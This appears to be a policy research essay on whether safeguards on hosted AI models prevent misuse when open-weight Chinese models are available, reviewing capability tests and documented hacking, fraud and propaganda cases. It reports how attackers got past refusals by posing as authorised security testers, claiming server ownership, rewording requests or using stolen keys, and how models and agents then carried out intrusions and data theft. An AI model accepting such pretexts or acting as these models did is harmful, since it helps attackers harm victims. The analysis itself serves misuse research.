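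OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is biased against it. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the Chinese models for harm, so an attacker could probably have got more out of them than these scores suggest. The extra risk from gpt-oss would then be even smaller, and the existing risk from open models would be larger.

The study also casts doubt on mild filtering of training data, one of the few safeguards that still work after a model's weights are published. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of certain biological data in gpt-oss's training. Its hosted model o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology once its refusals were trained away. But about half of that data remained in gpt-oss's training, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of removing all of it.

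#### Since August 2025

Open models have improved a lot since then. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. If their ability in biology has roughly kept up with their general ability, open-weight models have now passed the point at which OpenAI began to treat its own model as a serious biological risk.

CAISI's science results make this more plausible. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and the three leading American models scored between 79% and 83%. The gap was much larger in writing exploits, where GLM-5.2 scored 21% and the same three models scored 38% to 57%. But olympiad problems are a weak guide to weapons work, and CAISI did not check whether GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive biological questions were correct.

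None of these tests measures uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with a model than without one. To measure it, researchers would have to give some people a model, give others only the internet, and see which group got further with harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty. A model can beat experts on a written test and still be of little use to someone with poor laboratory technique. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the experts' score on the long written answers but scored below them on debugging laboratory procedures, which is closer to the help a novice would need.

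### Which harms fall where

The remaining gap does not matter for harms that open models can already help cause, such as phishing and synthetic sexual abuse images, but safeguards on hosted models keep their full value against harms that only those models can help cause.

Most of the cyberattacks in these tests fall between the two, because open models succeed at them but less often than hosted ones. The formula for harm prevented gives a rough estimate of how much this weakens the safeguards. Suppose that everyone a hosted model refuses switches to an open one (r = 1), that they could achieve nothing without AI (b = 0), and that harm is proportional to the success rate. The share of the safeguards' value that open models remove is then the open model's success rate divided by the hosted model's.

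| Task | Open model | Hosted model | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the simulated network | 10% (K3) | 65% (average of the best two) | 15% |
| Irregular's multi-stage scenarios | 23% (GLM-5.3) | 90% (GPT-6 Astra) | 26% |
| Arbitrary code execution in V8 | 17% (GLM-5.3) | 49% (best American models in July) | 35% |
| Working attacks in Anthropic's tests | 12% (GLM-5.3) | 14% (Mythos) | 86% |

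The percentages in the second and third rows are only a rough guide, because they combine results from tests with different set-ups. The first row assumes a single attempt. If someone could attack the network ten times without being caught, K3 would succeed at least once about 65% of the time and the hosted models almost always. The loss would then rise from 15% to about 65%.

So by late 2026 hosted safeguards had lost much of their value against people who want exploits for known flaws, and most of it if Anthropic's figures are representative. They kept most of their value against beginners who want a model to run a whole break-in for them. K3 and GLM-5.2 solved nothing in Irregular's tests of attacks on well-defended systems, so safeguards probably kept nearly all their value there, provided that hosted models can carry out such attacks.

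The gap's importance is harder to judge for biological weapons. Open models can probably supply much of the written knowledge that OpenAI's tests cover, and a refusal from a hosted model no longer keeps that knowledge from someone determined to get it. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that the main obstacle is laboratory work. If so, neither kind of model adds much, and the gap between them matters little. But if good troubleshooting advice from a model can get a novice past that obstacle, even a small lead for hosted models could be important, because one successful attack could kill a very large number of people.

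## What misuse of the Chinese open-weight models has been documented?

The substitution argument is about what misusers actually do, which tests of open models don't measure. The clearest public cases of misuse involving Chinese models all concern hacking. In the two cases where investigators established both which model the hackers used and how they accessed it, the model ran on another company's servers. None of the cases below has been confirmed to involve self-hosting.

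### LameHug

In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported malware it called LameHug. Hackers used a compromised email account to send it to government authorities in a ZIP file disguised as a ministry document, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. The Hacker News (2025) lists three versions, one with a file name advertising an uncensored AI image generator.

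LameHug is malware that steals documents. Such malware usually contains the commands it will run on the victim's computer, but LameHug contained plain-language descriptions of what the commands should do. When a victim opened the file, LameHug sent these descriptions through Hugging Face's API to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba programming model, which turned them into Windows commands. LameHug then ran the commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents from certain folders, and sent the results to a server the hackers controlled.

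Google calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL and had already seen APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using it in June. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. The hackers' later versions hid their code better.

CERT-UA linked LameHug to APT28 with only moderate confidence. It did not explain why, according to *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Google's own sighting makes the attribution more credible.

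The model contributed very little. In eSecurity Planet's *APT28’s Toolkit*, security specialist Özarslan points out that it only produced standard commands for inspecting a computer, and calls the technique "hardcoding with extra steps". A competent author would have written the commands into the malware, which would then have worked without an outside service. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that Google did not confirm whether this part of the malware works reliably. Generated commands can vary between victims, which might help the malware evade antivirus software, but that software could recognise the fixed descriptions instead.

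LameHug is also weak evidence that hosted safeguards push people to open models. A request for a command that lists running programs looks harmless, so ChatGPT or Claude would probably have answered it too. OpenAI or Anthropic might later have noticed the pattern of requests and closed the account, but Hugging Face could have done the same.

APT28 used Hugging Face, but it could have avoided that risk by running the model on its own server. The compressed model fits on a single good graphics card.

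### The hacker in Zhuhai

The most detailed case comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In July 2026 it described a Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai, in southern China, who goes by knaithe and KnYuan. The hacker controlled an AI agent through Telegram messages. In response to one message, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home directory, which exposed attack scripts, target lists, passwords for AI services and the agent's logs to the internet.

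The agent combined a DeepSeek model with Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a language model use a computer. The hacker reached the model through DeepSeek's own API and had a ready-made jailbreaking tool available. Unit 42 recovered the log of one session from May 2026 and found no instructions from the hacker after the initial task.

The agent first tried to exploit a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a public exploit, used a search engine for internet-connected systems to find 84 installations, and identified one that looked vulnerable. The attack failed because the target did not have the settings the exploit requires.

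The agent then looked for a better flaw. It compared how widely ten groups of products were used, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for popular exploits, and settled on n8n, a program for automating office tasks. The search engine listed 25,209 installations in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them, probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The exploit needed a web form that worked without a login, but the forms on these systems required one. The agent scanned more than 50 further targets without finding a suitable form, and the log ends there.

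All the confirmed harm came from attacks the hacker carried out by conventional means. The hacker extracted data from three organisations that used Citrix NetScaler, a system for managing network access, and ran commands on 11 servers for Marimo, a programming tool. The hacker also spent several days attacking a government body in Malaysia.

DeepSeek may have helped with these attacks indirectly. The hacker maintained a service that collected reports of new software flaws from 17 sources and used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones. Unit 42 does not connect this service to the successful attacks, but a hacker who learns of a flaw sooner has more time to use it before victims patch it.

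Unit 42 argues that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. That seems too high an estimate, since the agent checked the versions of about 40 servers, which a short script could also have done. It is more impressive that the agent gave up on one flaw, chose another and found new targets without help. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks and so benefits if they seem formidable, but it states clearly that the agent did not fully compromise any of its targets.

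#### Why the hacker used DeepSeek

The hacker also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models, but Unit 42 found only two sessions with the tool that used them. The server also had two Western tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both connected through a proxy service that made the hacker harder to trace. The hacker used Claude Code only to test the connection.

OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to this campaign. Unit 42 concludes that the hacker probably chose DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option.

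Of the cases here, this one comes closest to what the substitution argument predicts. But the hacker lives in China, where DeepSeek is directly available and the American models require a proxy, so the hacker could just as easily have chosen DeepSeek for convenience as because the American models refused.

It is also unclear how much Codex helped before OpenAI closed the account. The hacker had given it full access to the folders where exploits were being developed. Unit 42 found no record of the conversations, but calls the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks "notable". Codex, a hosted American model, may therefore have contributed more to the damage than DeepSeek did.

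Even if refusals did cause the switch, the hacker switched to DeepSeek's hosted service, so the switch did not depend on open weights.

### TeamT5 and the doubled attacks

In August 2026 the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 told Bloomberg that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI. The groups used DeepSeek and other open models for routine work and to develop malware (NDTV, *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*).

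TeamT5 described three of the groups. Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploits. Huapi used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. Teleboyi used DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains.

TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from these groups' operations, which are fairly good evidence that the groups used Chinese models. The evidence that the models caused the doubling is much weaker. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, and the article doesn't report the number of attacks, how many succeeded, or which periods TeamT5 compared.

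A rise after the groups adopted AI could also have other causes. They may have received more staff or new orders at about the same time, or groups already planning to expand may have been the first to adopt AI. TeamT5 may also have become better at detecting the groups.

Retellings of the story omit this uncertainty. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, hackers doubled their attacks "by integrating" DeepSeek into their operations. In the Bloomberg story, TeamT5 found only that the increase came after the groups adopted AI, and that DeepSeek was one of several models.

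Taiwan's own figures show no comparable jump up to the end of 2025. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites National Security Bureau counts of 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, a rise of about 10%. These counts do not directly test TeamT5's claim, because they cover only government networks and stop before 2026. But they suggest that the widespread adoption of DeepSeek in 2025 did not immediately double the total volume of attacks on Taiwan.

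#### Access and the choice of model

It is unclear from the Bloomberg story whether the groups used DeepSeek through its API or downloaded the model. The researchers say hackers like being able to customise it, which suggests that some work with the weights. They also mention its low running cost and weak safeguards, which could apply to either the API or a downloaded copy. Of the cases here, TeamT5's is the most likely to involve self-hosting, but no public evidence confirms it.

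TeamT5 had not recorded any incident involving Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run. But K3's weights had been public for only about a month, so there had been little time for anyone to misuse the model and get caught.

Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said DeepSeek was popular because it was fairly powerful and had few safeguards against hacking. He also called Western models "highly sought-after", although their safeguards take more effort to get past. Slime22, a Chinese hacking group, used Claude Code to move between systems inside a Taiwanese technology company. It got past Claude Code's safeguards by posing as an engineer doing a security test. The security firm CyCraft found that a Chinese startup that sells hacking tools and has about ten employees had used ChatGPT to help build software for decrypting a stolen database of Signal messages.

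Chinese hackers therefore had a cheap and permissive model available, but some still used American ones. That doesn't fit well with the strong form of the substitution argument, since a hacker has no reason to deceive Claude if DeepSeek is just as useful.

### The intrusion into Taiwanese government systems

In the most damaging of these attacks, hackers used AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems over four days in early July 2026. The Israeli company Dream discovered the attack, and Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed it on 13 August. Nobody has publicly identified the model the hackers used, so the attack is not evidence about Chinese models.

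According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the agents started at one government portal and read the public information it used to connect to other systems, which led them to 21 more. They got into 85 accounts by guessing passwords based on employee identifiers and solving the image puzzles meant to block automated programs, and they took more than 2,564 personnel records. The operation then targeted the nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, and others.

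None of these techniques was new. The agents' advantage was speed, because up to eight worked at once and chose many of their next steps themselves. But people still picked the targets and set up the system, and the ministry described a mix of conventional hacking and AI agents, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Tenable therefore calls the attack "near-autonomous".

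The hackers built their system from two open-source programs, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. The hacker in Zhuhai also used Hermes Agent. These programs only connect a model to tools, and the model can be open or closed. Lee reports that Dream could not determine which model the hackers used, so the attack can't be counted as a documented misuse of an open model. Tenable lists DeepSeek among the tools that shape attacks of this kind, but it identifies DeepSeek only in the Zhuhai attack.

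The system got past the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorised security test, which is the only clue to which model it was. An uncensored variant would not have needed that pretext, so the hackers were probably using a model with its refusals intact. It could have been an ordinary copy of DeepSeek or Qwen, or it could equally have been Claude, which Slime22 deceived in the same way.

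The attackers' identity is uncertain too. Their internal messages were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and their targets fit Chinese intelligence priorities. But only Dream has published an analysis of the attackers' files, and Taiwan has said only that the attack came from overseas. Tenable considers a contractor or a patriotic hacker slightly more likely than the Chinese state itself.

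If the model turns out to be Chinese, this case would be the best public evidence that such models can help cause serious harm. If it is American, the case would instead show that an attacker could get past a hosted model's safeguards with a simple lie.

### Fraud and other harms

Check Point's *CPR Finds Threat Actors Already Leveraging DeepSeek and Qwen* reports that in early 2025, soon after these Chinese models came out, criminals were sharing guides on how to jailbreak them, develop malware with them and get around anti-fraud checks. The security company describes this as a rapid shift away from ChatGPT.

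Check Point's later findings suggest that "shift" was too strong a word. According to its *AI Security Report 2025* (2025), ChatGPT and OpenAI's API were still the most popular models among criminals, who quickly test every major new release. Criminals can try DeepSeek without giving up ChatGPT. Check Point also describes criminal services that sell modified models, some made by jailbreaking hosted models and others by altering open ones such as DeepSeek. All this evidence shows that criminals want such models and know how to adapt them, but it doesn't link a Chinese model to any particular fraud with known victims.

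The cases above do not cover influence operations, terrorism, child sexual abuse material or biological weapons, so they can't show how often people use Chinese models for these purposes. A Chinese influence operation against Japan's prime minister went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but that case is mainly evidence about what happens after a refusal. The heavy use of open image generators to make child sexual abuse material is well documented, but those are different models from DeepSeek's R1 or Moonshot's Kimi. Tests of terrorism-related and biological requests measure what models will answer, not whether anyone has acted on the answers.

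Hacking may also be easier than fraud to trace to a particular model. Malware can contain the name of the model it calls, as LameHug did, but a fraudulent email contains nothing that reliably identifies the model that wrote it. A fraudster might therefore use Qwen for a year without any record showing it.

### Access routes and the ability that the attacks needed

The table lists the hacking cases. The last column is a judgement based on what the model did.

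| Case | Model | Access route | Result | Near-frontier ability needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | Another company's servers (Hugging Face) | Used against Ukrainian authorities; reliability unconfirmed | No |
| Hacker in Zhuhai | DeepSeek, version unknown | DeepSeek's own API | Agent's attacks failed; manual attacks succeeded | No |
| Grimfengxi | DeepSeek | Unknown | Exploit code | Unclear |
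| Huapi | Probably DeepSeek | Unknown | Attack on a company's email system | Unclear |
| Teleboyi | DeepSeek | Unknown | List of addresses and map of domains | No |
| Taiwanese government systems | Unknown | Unknown | 85 accounts and over 2,564 records compromised | Unclear |

None of the six cases is confirmed to involve self-hosting. Two used other routes, and the route is unknown in the remaining four. Of the two cases with known routes, only LameHug depended on open weights, because Hugging Face could not have offered the Qwen model if Alibaba had kept it private.

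Self-hosting may be more common than this suggests, since the developer can't see it and, as Cisco Talos points out, cloud-based AI tools leave logs of their prompts on the user's computer. This is less of a concern in the Zhuhai case, because Unit 42 found the hacker's whole working directory by accident and would probably have found traces of a self-hosted model there too.

Cost is probably one reason hackers use a hosted service instead of running a model themselves. The largest DeepSeek models need expensive hardware, while DeepSeek's own API is very cheap. A hacker with cheap access to a permissive model gains little from running it privately, unless the operator starts closing accounts or passing records to the police. According to Lee, the Chinese developers do not report crimes committed with their models, so hackers have less reason to fear exposure than they would with OpenAI.

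#### Hackers from blocked countries

The identified hackers in these cases are from China, except those behind LameHug, who are from Russia. The Taiwanese case probably also originated in China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China or Russia, so all these hackers would have to evade a block to use ChatGPT or Claude.

The block is far from complete. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", through which Chinese AI companies get access to American models. The hacker in Zhuhai used a similar service. But evading the block still takes money and effort, and it gives the American operator another reason to close the account.

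For someone in China, DeepSeek is the obvious model to start with, much as ChatGPT is in the United States. Its use by Chinese hackers is therefore weak evidence that people switch to it from hosted Western models. With the partial exception of the hacker in Zhuhai, no one in these cases left a hosted Western model because its safeguards stopped them. We can also learn very little from these cases about a fraudster in Texas or Germany, who can open a ChatGPT account in minutes and may never have tried a Chinese model.

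#### Models well below the frontier

None of the cases clearly required a model near the frontier. LameHug used a model small enough to run on a home computer, and Teleboyi's list of addresses could have been made without a language model. Lee describes a Chinese contractor group that used a system designed by human engineers to scan networks on an industrial scale from 2018 to June 2026. The exploit code that Grimfengxi wrote is the most likely exception, because model quality matters a lot for that work, but TeamT5 doesn't say in its public description how difficult the exploits were.

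Open models trail the frontier by months, but that lag made little visible difference to these hackers. They chose models that were cheap, permissive and good enough for routine work. They could also have done much of that work without AI, so a refusal by a hosted model would have prevented little harm even if no open-weight models had existed.

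## Did hosted safeguards stop misusers, and what did those who were stopped do next?

Some Chinese hackers kept using Claude and Codex in 2026, although DeepSeek was cheaper and more permissive. This is possibly because the American models' safeguards rarely hindered them, an explanation supported by session logs that investigators recovered. When a model did refuse, people usually reworded the request or argued, and carried on with the same model. Only one hacker in these records clearly moved to an uncensored model and succeeded with it.

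### Openly malicious requests and ambiguous ones

The leading American models do fairly well in tests with openly malicious requests. In CAISI's September 2025 test, for example, they answered only 8% of such requests under a common jailbreak.

Few real misusers say what they are doing, though. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking criminal developing software to steal passwords. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious programs, so the criminal asked for components that also have legitimate uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI calls this a "gray zone". To find such users, it looks for patterns in their behaviour instead of judging each request alone.

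The size of the gray zone depends on the subject. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a company can strictly block such questions without inconveniencing many users. Anthropic runs classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and CAISI found the American models much less willing than the Chinese ones to answer sensitive biological questions. Some people still try, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

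A criminal's hacking request can be identical to a legitimate one, because security professionals also routinely look for flaws and write exploits. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos, a security research group, had hoped that models would offer more protection but acknowledged that this overlap leaves them "in a tough spot".

Fraud may be even harder to recognise, since much of it consists of friendly messages and translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a dating scam, very likely based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write advertisements and messages and probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. OpenAI banned the accounts but mentions no refusals in this case.

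### The hacker with a stolen copy of Claude

Tom Uren's main example, the unskilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies, shows how little safeguards can achieve against someone who gives a plausible excuse. The hacker had taken over a server and was running Claude Code and Codex on it. The server's owner noticed, copied the hacker's working directory and gave it to security researchers at OALABS. They recovered more than 1,000 sessions, including the hacker's prompts and every policy violation the tools had recorded.

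The inexperienced hacker often typed little more than "recon this", according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). Claude then looked for exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote the exploits and collected the data. The hacker also carelessly asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

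Across all these sessions, Codex recorded one policy violation and Claude recorded nine. Even if each violation had ended its session, he would have lost only about 1% of the sessions. After most violations, he reworded the request and continued. Claude's higher count doesn't show that it was stricter, because he used it for almost all the hacking.

Most of the violations came late, when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. Both models often identified this as a step that a genuine security test wouldn't include, but he still eventually got a list of suggestions, including extortion and selling the data. The safeguards did not prevent the break-ins. They may have hindered his attempt to profit from them, but the logs don't show whether he made any money.

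OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Both were at least a generation behind the frontier when the findings came out, and OALABS concedes that newer models might have been less likely to help.

In the British tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks, and GLM-5.2 matched it on the simulated company network. So by June 2026 the hacker could have found an open model roughly as capable as the one he was using. An OALABS researcher thinks a less restrictive model such as Kimi could probably have carried out the same attacks. That is more plausible than Qwen 3.6, which Uren suggested, but OALABS doesn't report testing it, and a model with equal scores might not handle the hacker's vague instructions as well.

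He had no reason to find out, because Claude nearly always complied and, since he had stolen it, cost him nothing. The installation belonged to a software developer whose server had been compromised on 2 February 2026. Two weeks later someone copied the whole server, including Claude, to a machine the attacker controlled. The hacker's directory also contained other stolen Claude installations. An identity check would have confirmed the developer's identity, and a ban would have applied to the developer's account.

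The researchers still oppose broader refusals. They ran into several Claude policy violations while building a harmless tool to analyse the logs. They also argue that stricter models would hurt defenders more than attackers, because attackers can turn to older or less restrictive models. Their own experience supports the point about defenders, but this case can't test the substitution argument about attackers, because the hacker was never stopped for long enough to need another model.

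### Other hackers' logs

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, covers a wider group of hackers who accidentally exposed their logs. Talos found the safeguards gave little protection on any platform. Most of the hackers got past them just by claiming to have permission. One group automated entire break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that a model had refused.

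The models were also inconsistent. One refused to run an exploit against a live website and asked a Brazilian user for written authorisation. In other sessions, the same user only had to claim ownership of a server before the model helped with attacks on it.

Some refusals came too late. A person with little programming knowledge asked a model for a tool that floods websites with traffic and said it was for testing a home network. The model started to object once it became clear that the tool was controlling other people's devices, but by then it had built a working version and the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The user kept arguing with the same model instead of trying another, and every later repair took a long argument, so the refusals did have some effect.

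#### The hacker who switched

A Spanish-speaking hacker who wanted to steal cryptocurrency built an AI agent to find flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The agent's model refused, and after spending a lot of time trying to persuade it, the hacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the agent copied an app's database, with details of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal.

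This case fits the first prediction of the substitution argument, because the hacker was refused, switched to an uncensored model and then succeeded. The refusal delayed the hacker somewhat but seems to have prevented very little. An uncensored model might not do as well against harder targets, since some of these apps had serious design mistakes, such as a developer mode that let anyone skip the login. Talos doesn't name the uncensored model or say whether the hacker ran it on their own hardware, so the case isn't confirmed to involve a Chinese model or self-hosting.

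It is also hard to tell how common such switches are. Talos worked largely from logs left by tools such as Claude Code and Codex, so its sample probably underrepresents people who had already left hosted models.

### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

The best-known refusal came in mid-October 2025, when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a propaganda campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. She had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia. The user already had a six-part draft plan, which included negative comments about Takaichi, complaints from fake foreign residents and anger about American tariffs.

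At the end of October, the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign. The report followed most of the original plan and listed hashtags that the campaign had launched. OpenAI found those hashtags on several websites, next to memes that matched the description. The campaign had evidently gone ahead, and OpenAI found no sign that its models had produced the posts.

OpenAI does not say whether another model replaced ChatGPT. The user's other reports described a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff and locally deployed, mostly Chinese AI models. According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, and the claim concerns the wider effort rather than the Takaichi campaign.

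ChatGPT's refusal didn't stop the campaign, but this doesn't show that the campaign went ahead because of an open-weight model. The user had written most of the plan before asking ChatGPT, and one report mentioned 300 people in the province who did this kind of work. They could have finished the plan themselves. In the formula for harm prevented, b (the harm done without AI) was probably close to h (the harm done with the hosted model). If so, the refusal would have prevented little even if DeepSeek had never existed.

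The campaign failed. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108. Account removals and follower counts are better explanations for this than the refusal having forced the user to work with a worse model. The user reported that social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. OpenAI also traced six posts on X by a Russian operation to one batch of ChatGPT output. The most popular got over 150,000 views and the least popular got 57, most likely because the accounts had different numbers of followers.

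The user returned to ChatGPT to edit sensitive reports two weeks after it had refused them, even though they had access to local Chinese models. This suggests they found ChatGPT more useful or convenient for this work. Their return also gave OpenAI the evidence it needed to expose the operation, which would have been much harder if they had switched completely to a local model.

### Other refused and banned users

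In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a group of Chinese-language accounts had used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and improve malware, and had also asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. They seemed to be exploring a system that would collect email addresses from the web and write a suitable message for each person. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether they built it or which model they used.

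OpenAI doesn't link these users' interest in DeepSeek to a refusal. ChatGPT was already writing phishing emails for them, so a low price for large volumes of text could explain their interest just as well. They were also considering DeepSeek as an addition to ChatGPT rather than a replacement.

The table shows what happened after a refusal or ban in the cases where investigators could see it.

| Who | What the safeguard did | What happened next | Source |
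|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish-speaking hacker | Model refused to look for flaws | Moved to an uncensored model and succeeded | Cisco Talos |
| Person controlling Android televisions | Model resisted further work on the attack tool | Kept arguing with the same model | Cisco Talos |
| User linked to Chinese law enforcement | ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign | Campaign went ahead; user returned to ChatGPT for editing | OpenAI |
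| Russian-speaking malware developer | ChatGPT refused direct requests | Asked for harmless-looking components | OpenAI |
| Seller of an election-manipulation service in Malaysia | Claude refused several requests, some only in part | Toned down the wording | Anthropic |
| Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | Claude refused to name people as militants | Used anonymous sources instead | Anthropic |
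| Influence operation "A2Z" | OpenAI disrupted the operation | Anthropic disrupted another operation linked to the same actor | OpenAI |

Only one of the seven certainly moved to an uncensored model. The actor behind A2Z used a second American company's model. The hacker in Zhuhai, whose requests OpenAI's safeguards had sometimes refused, may also have switched, but used DeepSeek's own hosted service.

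Some refusals limited the harm even though the user then reworded the request. The propagandist in the Central African Republic had wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Stories that cite anonymous sources are still propaganda, but they are less likely to get a particular person arrested.

These cases aren't enough to estimate r, the share of stopped people who switch to an open model. If someone downloads Qwen after a refusal and never returns, the company that refused has a record only of the refused request. OpenAI learned what became of the Takaichi campaign because the user told ChatGPT about it. The true share is therefore probably higher than the table suggests, but nobody can tell by how much.

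### The trade in access to hosted models

Misusers showed little sign in 2026 of losing interest in hosted models, as they should have if open models had become good substitutes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a growing range of tools and services that provide anonymous access to premium models. One hacking group linked to China tried out software that automatically opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another combined Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts into a shared pool. Spare accounts allow a group to keep working after a ban.

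Other misusers steal access to hosted models. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's programs use a model. The activist targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

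One Russian-speaking criminal went further and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed. The criminal already had stolen keys for existing models, so this is unusually clear evidence that someone wanted a better model and not just free use of one.

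Hackers in China also chose Claude even though DeepSeek was the easier option. In September 2025, eight months after R1's release, a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets and broke into a few of them. A later group, probably based in Changsha, used Claude to target about fifty organisations and to search security products for unknown flaws.

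Anthropic's cases show that in 2026 some hackers who could get both open and hosted models still used hosted ones. Anthropic can only report misuse of its own models, so its cases don't show how many other hackers prefer open ones.

#### Xanthorox

Xanthorox is a chatbot that costs $300 a month, payable only in cryptocurrency. Its maker says it is for research and legitimate security testing, but it is well known among cybercriminals. The maker advertised it as an independent model running on private servers, outside the control of companies such as Google and OpenAI.

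That was untrue. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo got the chatbot to reveal its standing instructions. Many of these told the model to ignore its restrictions, which the maker would have had little reason to include if it had built the model itself. The chatbot also identified itself as Google's Gemini. Chatbots often give wrong answers about themselves, but Google confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox relied on several commercial AI products, and said it had disabled the accounts involved.

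Xanthorox's maker could have used a free uncensored model instead. Sancho and colleagues think the maker chose commercial models because they were better, and cheaper to run for the same quality. But Xanthorox was announced in October 2024, three months before R1 came out, so the choice may partly reflect how weak open models were then. 10a Labs has since found a similar service that offers an altered version of GLM.

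Dependence on Google also had drawbacks for Xanthorox. It couldn't browse the internet, and its maker banned customers from creating phishing sites. Sancho and colleagues suggest the maker was afraid Google would notice such activity. If so, Google's monitoring restricted what criminals could do with the service even though Gemini's refusals had failed.

The customers thought they were paying for a private, independent model, so there is demand for a model that no large company can monitor, even if the seller found it easier to resell Gemini. Anthropic describes the opposite fraud, in which a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude", secretly sent the requests to a different model and stole the customers' passwords. Misusers evidently want both quality, which is higher in hosted models, and privacy, which is greater with open ones.

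### Why misusers stay with hosted models

Better quality is part of the explanation, at least for skilled hackers. It would explain the search for an unreleased Claude model, and it fits the view of TeamT5's chief analyst that Chinese hackers value Western models despite their stricter safeguards. But quality can't explain the Cambodian dating scam. Many open models can write flirtatious messages and translate them into Indonesian, so the scammers would have lost little by switching.

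Convenience and cost probably matter for both groups. ChatGPT needs no special hardware. Stolen access is free and hides the user, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. Anthropic adds that stolen keys have resale value. These advantages would exist even if Claude were no better than GLM, so the trade in stolen keys is weaker evidence of a quality gap than it first appears.

Weak safeguards are the simplest explanation for why the scammers and the hacker with stolen Claude access stayed on hosted models, since neither met much resistance. Weak safeguards also make the other two explanations hard to test, because when safeguards rarely get in the way, even a small advantage in quality or convenience is enough to keep someone on a hosted model.

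Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found malicious hacking with its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but none with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful hacking, and these may have put misusers off. But Mythos was new, few people had access to it, and Anthropic withdrew both models in June. The company may also have missed some misuse.

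If the safeguards were the reason, the nearest substitute for a well-guarded Claude model was an older Claude model with weaker safeguards, so hackers could switch models without going to another company. In that case, Anthropic could learn much more about what hackers switch to by protecting Opus as strictly as Mythos, because hackers would then have to choose between another company's hosted model, an open model and working without AI.

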